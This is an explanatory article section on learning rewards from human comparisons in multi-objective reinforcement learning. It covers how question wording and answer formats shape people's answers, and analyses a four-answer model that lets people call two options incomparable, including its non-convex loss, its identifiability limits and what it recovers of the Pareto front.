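The way a question is presented can change people's answers even when the options stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare two paths in a delivery game, showing 39 of them the total points for each path, 43 the regret of each path, and 42 neither. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the displayed numbers, but people's choices shifted towards the paths that scored better on the number they saw. Rewards learned from these choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often, provided the algorithm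 assumed that people were using that number.

Changing the question's wording had small effects that were hard to predict. With nine people per version, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards total points, compared with asking which path they preferred. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the expected outcome, but this wording significantly shifted answers towards regret instead.

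The driving study may have had a similar problem. Its overall question was which car people would choose to get them to their destination, and its question about quickness also mentioned reaching the destination. This could have made speed more prominent in the overall choice, but the study did not test other wordings.

Making people's answers fit the algorithm's assumptions does not always improve the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one group to add up points, and the group followed that rule, but the rewards learned from their answers produced worse behaviour than those learned from an untrained group. The researchers attribute this to too many reward functions being consistent with answers based on total points.

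The answer format also affects how people respond. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 360 people. Each person used one format to judge news summaries or photo colours while an algorithm tried to improve them. The formats included rating one option, choosing between two and ranking a list. People who rated one option at a time went through more rounds than people who compared pairs. For summaries, people who had to rank a list without ties chose "I don't know" more often than those who could mark options as equal. A forced ranking can therefore make people look uncertain when they consider two options equally good.

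Ou and colleagues recommend a ranked list that allows ties and lets people show how far apart the options are. For photos, the algorithm estimated that people got more of what they wanted with this format than with the other ranked lists. For summaries, their statistics show no significant difference. The estimate is also based on people's answers, which the format itself changes, so it is not an independent measure of satisfaction.

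## Comparison-based reinforcement learning: when neither option is better

A customer who watches the delivery robot make trips A and C may decline to choose, because A is faster and C is safer. Designers often let people skip such pairs, which then drop out of the dataset. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning from the refusal instead.

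In comparison-based reinforcement learning, a person sees two trajectories and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the first is worse, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The question doesn't mention weights. The method uses the answers to learn a reward vector, which an ordinary multi-objective algorithm can then use to train policies.

### Equal or incomparable

A person has no favourite between two options they find equal or incomparable, but slightly improving one option can distinguish the two cases. Suppose the company makes A slightly faster and slightly safer, moving it to (10.1, 0.1). A customer who found A and C exactly equal should now choose A, but one who found them incomparable may still be unable to choose, because A is still far less safe than C.

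People can also fail to rank two options because the question is ambiguous or they lack information. Drago and colleagues model only the refusals that come from a conflict between objectives.

Standard utility theory doesn't allow for such refusals, because its completeness axiom requires a rational person to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without this axiom, which he doubted both as a description of people and as a standard of rationality. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems was false as stated. The theorem does hold when a finite number of linear functions define the person's ranking, as they do for someone with a fixed list of objectives.

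Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent the preferences of a person who satisfies the other standard axioms. The person prefers one option to another when every function in the set agrees. If the customer's two functions are speed and safety, this rule is Pareto dominance, which ranks C above D and leaves A and C unranked. The person can still act sensibly by choosing any option that no other option beats.

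Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir, in which people postponed decisions more often when the options conflicted, and a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people who could postpone chose more consistently than people who had to decide. They also cite Dhar's 1997 finding that people postpone more when options are similarly attractive. A single "can't decide" button would therefore mix ties with conflicts, and the four-answer method depends on people telling the two apart.

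### Four scores instead of two

The new model, called the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score. Let δ be the vector of score gaps between the first option and the second, with one gap for each objective, and let δ̄ be their average. The spread of the gaps is

spread(δ) = √( (δ₁ − δ̄)² + (δ₂ − δ̄)² + … )

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + δ₂ + …) / 2 |
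| First is worse | −(δ₁ + δ₂ + …) / 2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γ · spread(δ) + β |

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The conflict sensitivity γ sets how strongly uneven gaps raise the probability of "incomparable", while α and β set how readily the person answers "equal" and "incomparable" in general. These three parameters are unrelated to the earlier uses of the same letters. With one objective and no "incomparable" answers, the model reduces to a 1970 extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties.

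Here are two pairs from the robot example, with γ = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0. Comparing A with C gives gaps of (4, −6), which add up to −2 and have a spread of 7.07. Comparing C with D gives gaps of (2, 2), which have no spread.

| Answer | A against C: score | Probability | C against D: score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | −1 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.73 |
| First is worse | 1 | 0.07 | −2 | 0.01 |
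| Equal | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Incomparable | 3.54 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.10 |

Although the question states no weights, the model still trades objectives off against each other. When the person chooses an option, the odds of choosing one over the other depend on the unweighted sum of the score gaps, so the model represents a customer who cares more about speed by giving speed larger scores.

### Conditions on the parameters

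Drago and colleagues require "better" to be the model's most likely answer when the first option is far ahead on every objective, and "worse" when it is far behind on every one. "Equal" must be the most likely when all the gaps are zero, and "incomparable" when the gaps are large and equal in size but some favour the first option and others the second.

The model meets these requirements if α > 0 ≥ β and γ is above 0 for two objectives or above 0.31 for three.

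A further condition is that "better" should be more likely than "incomparable" whenever the first option Pareto-dominates the second. This requires γ to be below 0.71 for two objectives and below 0.61 for three. For four or more objectives, no value of γ satisfies both conditions.

The conditions clash because the spread measures how uneven the gaps are, whether or not they have opposite signs. With the parameters above, if one trip is 4 points faster than another and exactly as safe, the model still gives "incomparable" a probability of 0.31, against 0.56 for "better". Conversely, when a trip gains on one objective and loses on the other, "better" becomes more likely than "incomparable" once the gain is about six times the loss.

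### Why the loss is not convex

Training is easiest when the loss is convex, meaning that the loss halfway between two points never exceeds the average of the losses at those points. Any local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score gap. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their four requirements can have a convex loss for every answer.

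The worked example shows the problem. If the person answers "incomparable", the loss is 0.10 when the gaps are (5, −5) or (−5, 5), but 1.54 halfway between them, at (0, 0).

The proof also covers all other models. Consider gaps of (t, −t), with t running from very negative to very positive. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer at both ends, so its loss levels off at a finite value at each end. A convex loss can do this only if it is constant, so the probability of "incomparable" must be the same for every t. It must also be below one half, because "equal" has to be more likely in the middle. By the same reasoning, the probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both ends. "Better" and "worse" then have positive probabilities there, so these must also be constant. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, the probability of "equal" is constant too, and is therefore zero even at t =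 0, where "equal" should be the most likely answer.

Training can settle on a reward vector that is not the best fit. With two objectives, the errors come from pairs where the person answered "incomparable" and the model reverses which option is better on each objective, for instance by treating A as the safer trip and C as the faster one. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error in the predicted answers. One part of the bound shrinks as the dataset grows, but the other is proportional to the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink.

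For two objectives, they also give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving many convex problems, one for each consistent way of assigning the conflicts. It is practical only when the reward depends on a few features of the behaviour. With 100 "incomparable" answers, the worst case rises from 4,951 problems for three features to around 10²³ for 25. Nobody has an equivalent procedure for three objectives.

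Giving up a requirement can make the loss convex. In *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, a 2024–25 master's thesis that preceded the paper, Bianconi tried a model in which "incomparable" has a constant score. The loss is convex, but the model learned the same reward for every objective, so it could not represent conflicts between them.

### Reward vectors that produce the same answers

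Even unlimited data and perfect training would not fully determine the rewards. With two objectives, the four scores depend on the gaps only through δ₁ + δ₂ and γ · |δ₁ − δ₂|. The answers therefore determine the sum of the two rewards, but not each reward separately.

Gaps of (4, −6) and (−6, 4) produce identical answers, so the answers don't show which of the model's outputs represents speed. An engineer could find out by watching what the trained robot does.

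The other is how strongly the objectives conflict, because a larger difference between the gaps has the same effect as a larger γ. Drago and colleagues deal with this by fixing γ at a value that is at least as high as the person's own. If the customer's γ is 0.5 and the engineer sets it to 1, the model halves every difference between the objectives:

| Policy | True scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|
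| A | (10, 0) | (7.5, 2.5) |
| B | (0, 10) | (2.5, 7.5) |
| C | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |

A and C now tie at a speed weight of 0.7 instead of 0.6, so a user who sets it to 0.65 gets C when they should get A. A Pb-MORL teacher who moves every stated weight halfway towards 0.5 causes the same error, but here it occurs even though the customer answered perfectly.

With three objectives the ambiguity is much worse. The answers determine only the sum of the gaps and their spread, and infinitely many reward vectors share both. For example, if one trip is 3 points faster than another and equal on safety and comfort, the gaps are (3, 0, 0), but gaps of (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and spread. A model could swap gaps in this way for every pair at once and still fit all the answers perfectly, while scoring the faster trip as slower, safer and more comfortable.

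### What remains of the Pareto front

Drago and colleagues then ask whether policies trained on such a reward would still be good. Their main results assume that the learned model predicts the person's answers exactly. The policy that is best at equal weights, which is C in the robot example, is always correct because it depends only on the sum.

With two objectives, every policy that is best under some weights on the learned reward is also best under some weights on the true reward, but the learned reward may miss part of the front. When the engineer sets γ to twice its true value, weights from 0 to 1 act like true weights from 0.25 to 0.75, a range that still finds A, B and C. When γ is above 2.5, five times its true value, only C is found. Setting γ too low is also dangerous, because at half the true value, putting all the weight on speed would act like a weight of 1.5 on speed and −0.5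 on safety, which rewards unsafe trips.

With three objectives, a trained policy is guaranteed to be on the true front only when the weights are fairly balanced. If two of the objectives have equal weights, the third can have a weight of up to about two-thirds. Beyond that, another policy could beat the trained one on every objective by as much as a quarter of the widest objective's range. The researchers prove that this limit cannot be improved in general. For four or more objectives, they have no useful guarantee beyond fairly balanced weights.

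A policy on the Pareto front can still suit the user badly. In the three-objective example, a user who puts 0.6 on speed and 0.2 on each of the others would get the Pareto-optimal policy for true weights of about 0.07 on speed and 0.47 on each of the others. This policy is close to the opposite of what the user asked for.

### Simulated answers only

The paper's only experiment is an illustration that uses a scripted teacher. An agent moves around a 25-cell grid with up to three objectives: reaching a target, staying near the top row and keeping away from obstacles. In each of ten runs, the teacher answered 5,000 comparisons according to the new model, and the algorithm knew the teacher's γ.

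With two objectives, the algorithm recovered the target reward almost exactly and the top-row reward up to a constant. With three, it mixed the rewards together, as expected from the theory. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two rewards, and the top-row reward became positive at the target. Drago and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards and left a fuller evaluation to later work.

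Bianconi tested two models closely related to this one on a similar grid. Repeated fits from different starting points ended with nearly the same loss, so local minima caused little trouble there. The amount of data mattered more. With three objectives, one model predicted the teacher's answers with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect) when the teacher had labelled all 44,850 pairs of 300 trajectories. The score fell to 0.68 with 5,000 pairs and 0.28 with 1,000. At the pace of LEMUR's human trial, one person would need about 12 hours to give 5,000 answers.

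Errors in the teacher's answers also lowered the F1 score, from 0.96 when the teacher always gave the most likely answer to 0.74 when a random wrong answer replaced one in ten. Bianconi knew of no public dataset in which people could answer "incomparable", so neither work shows how real people would use that answer.

### What discarding undecided answers loses

Bianconi also fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model after discarding every "incomparable" answer. It learned a single reward that resembled an average of the objectives.

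In the robot example, out of 100 answers about A and C, about 88 would be "incomparable", 4 would be "equal", 7 would favour C and 1 would favour A. If a designer keeps only the eight answers that favour an option, C wins seven of them. The best-fitting single reward is then the sum of speed and safety, which is 12 for C and 10 each for A and B. A robot trained on this reward would follow C for every customer, and nothing in the remaining data would suggest that some customers might want A or B.

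Counting each undecided answer as half a win for each side does not solve the problem, because the model would then put C ahead of A by only 0.12 points instead of 2 and score a sharp conflict as a near-tie.

### The case against stated weights

Drago and colleagues criticise methods such as Pb-MORL, in which the teacher judges under a stated weight, for effectively reducing the problem to a single objective. Once the weight on speed is set to 0.7, every trip has one score, so any two trips can be compared. They also say that the person must be able to put numbers on speed and safety before combining them. Bianconi objects that people who do not know which objectives the reward model contains may each have different objectives in mind when they answer. The four-answer method does not avoid this problem entirely, because the designer still has to know the number of objectives and tell the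 person what they are.

The criticism is right about each question but not about the learning problem as a whole, because Pb-MORL varies the weights between questions. The weight at which a teacher switches from C to A shows the exchange rate between speed and safety and which objective is which, whereas an answer of "incomparable" shows only that the two conflict. Drago and colleagues concede that stated weights supply the information their comparisons lack.

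Their own method infers the size of a conflict from how often the person gives each answer, so it relies on the assumed link between scores and probabilities. Suppose a perfectly consistent customer answers "incomparable" whenever neither trip dominates. They would give that answer about A and C every time, even if A's speed advantage were ten times larger. The customer's answers would show which trips dominate which, but nothing about the exchange rate.

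The choice between the methods therefore depends on what people can do reliably:

| Question | What the person has to do | What accurate answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | Weigh the objectives by their own priorities | The separate scores |
| Which is better if speed counts 70 per cent? | Apply someone else's weights, on a scale they have to invent | Little, if the weights vary enough |
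| Which is faster, and which is safer? | Judge one objective at a time | The exchange rate between objectives |
| Better, worse, equal or incomparable? | Decide whether either is better, and tell a tie from a conflict | Which objective is which, the strength of the conflict and, with three or more objectives, the separate scores |

If a customer calls A and C incomparable, the designer could fill some of these gaps by then asking which trip is faster. With two objectives, one reliable answer would show which output of the reward model represents speed. Answers about other pairs would also narrow down the strength of the conflict, because they show where one trip stops being faster than another.
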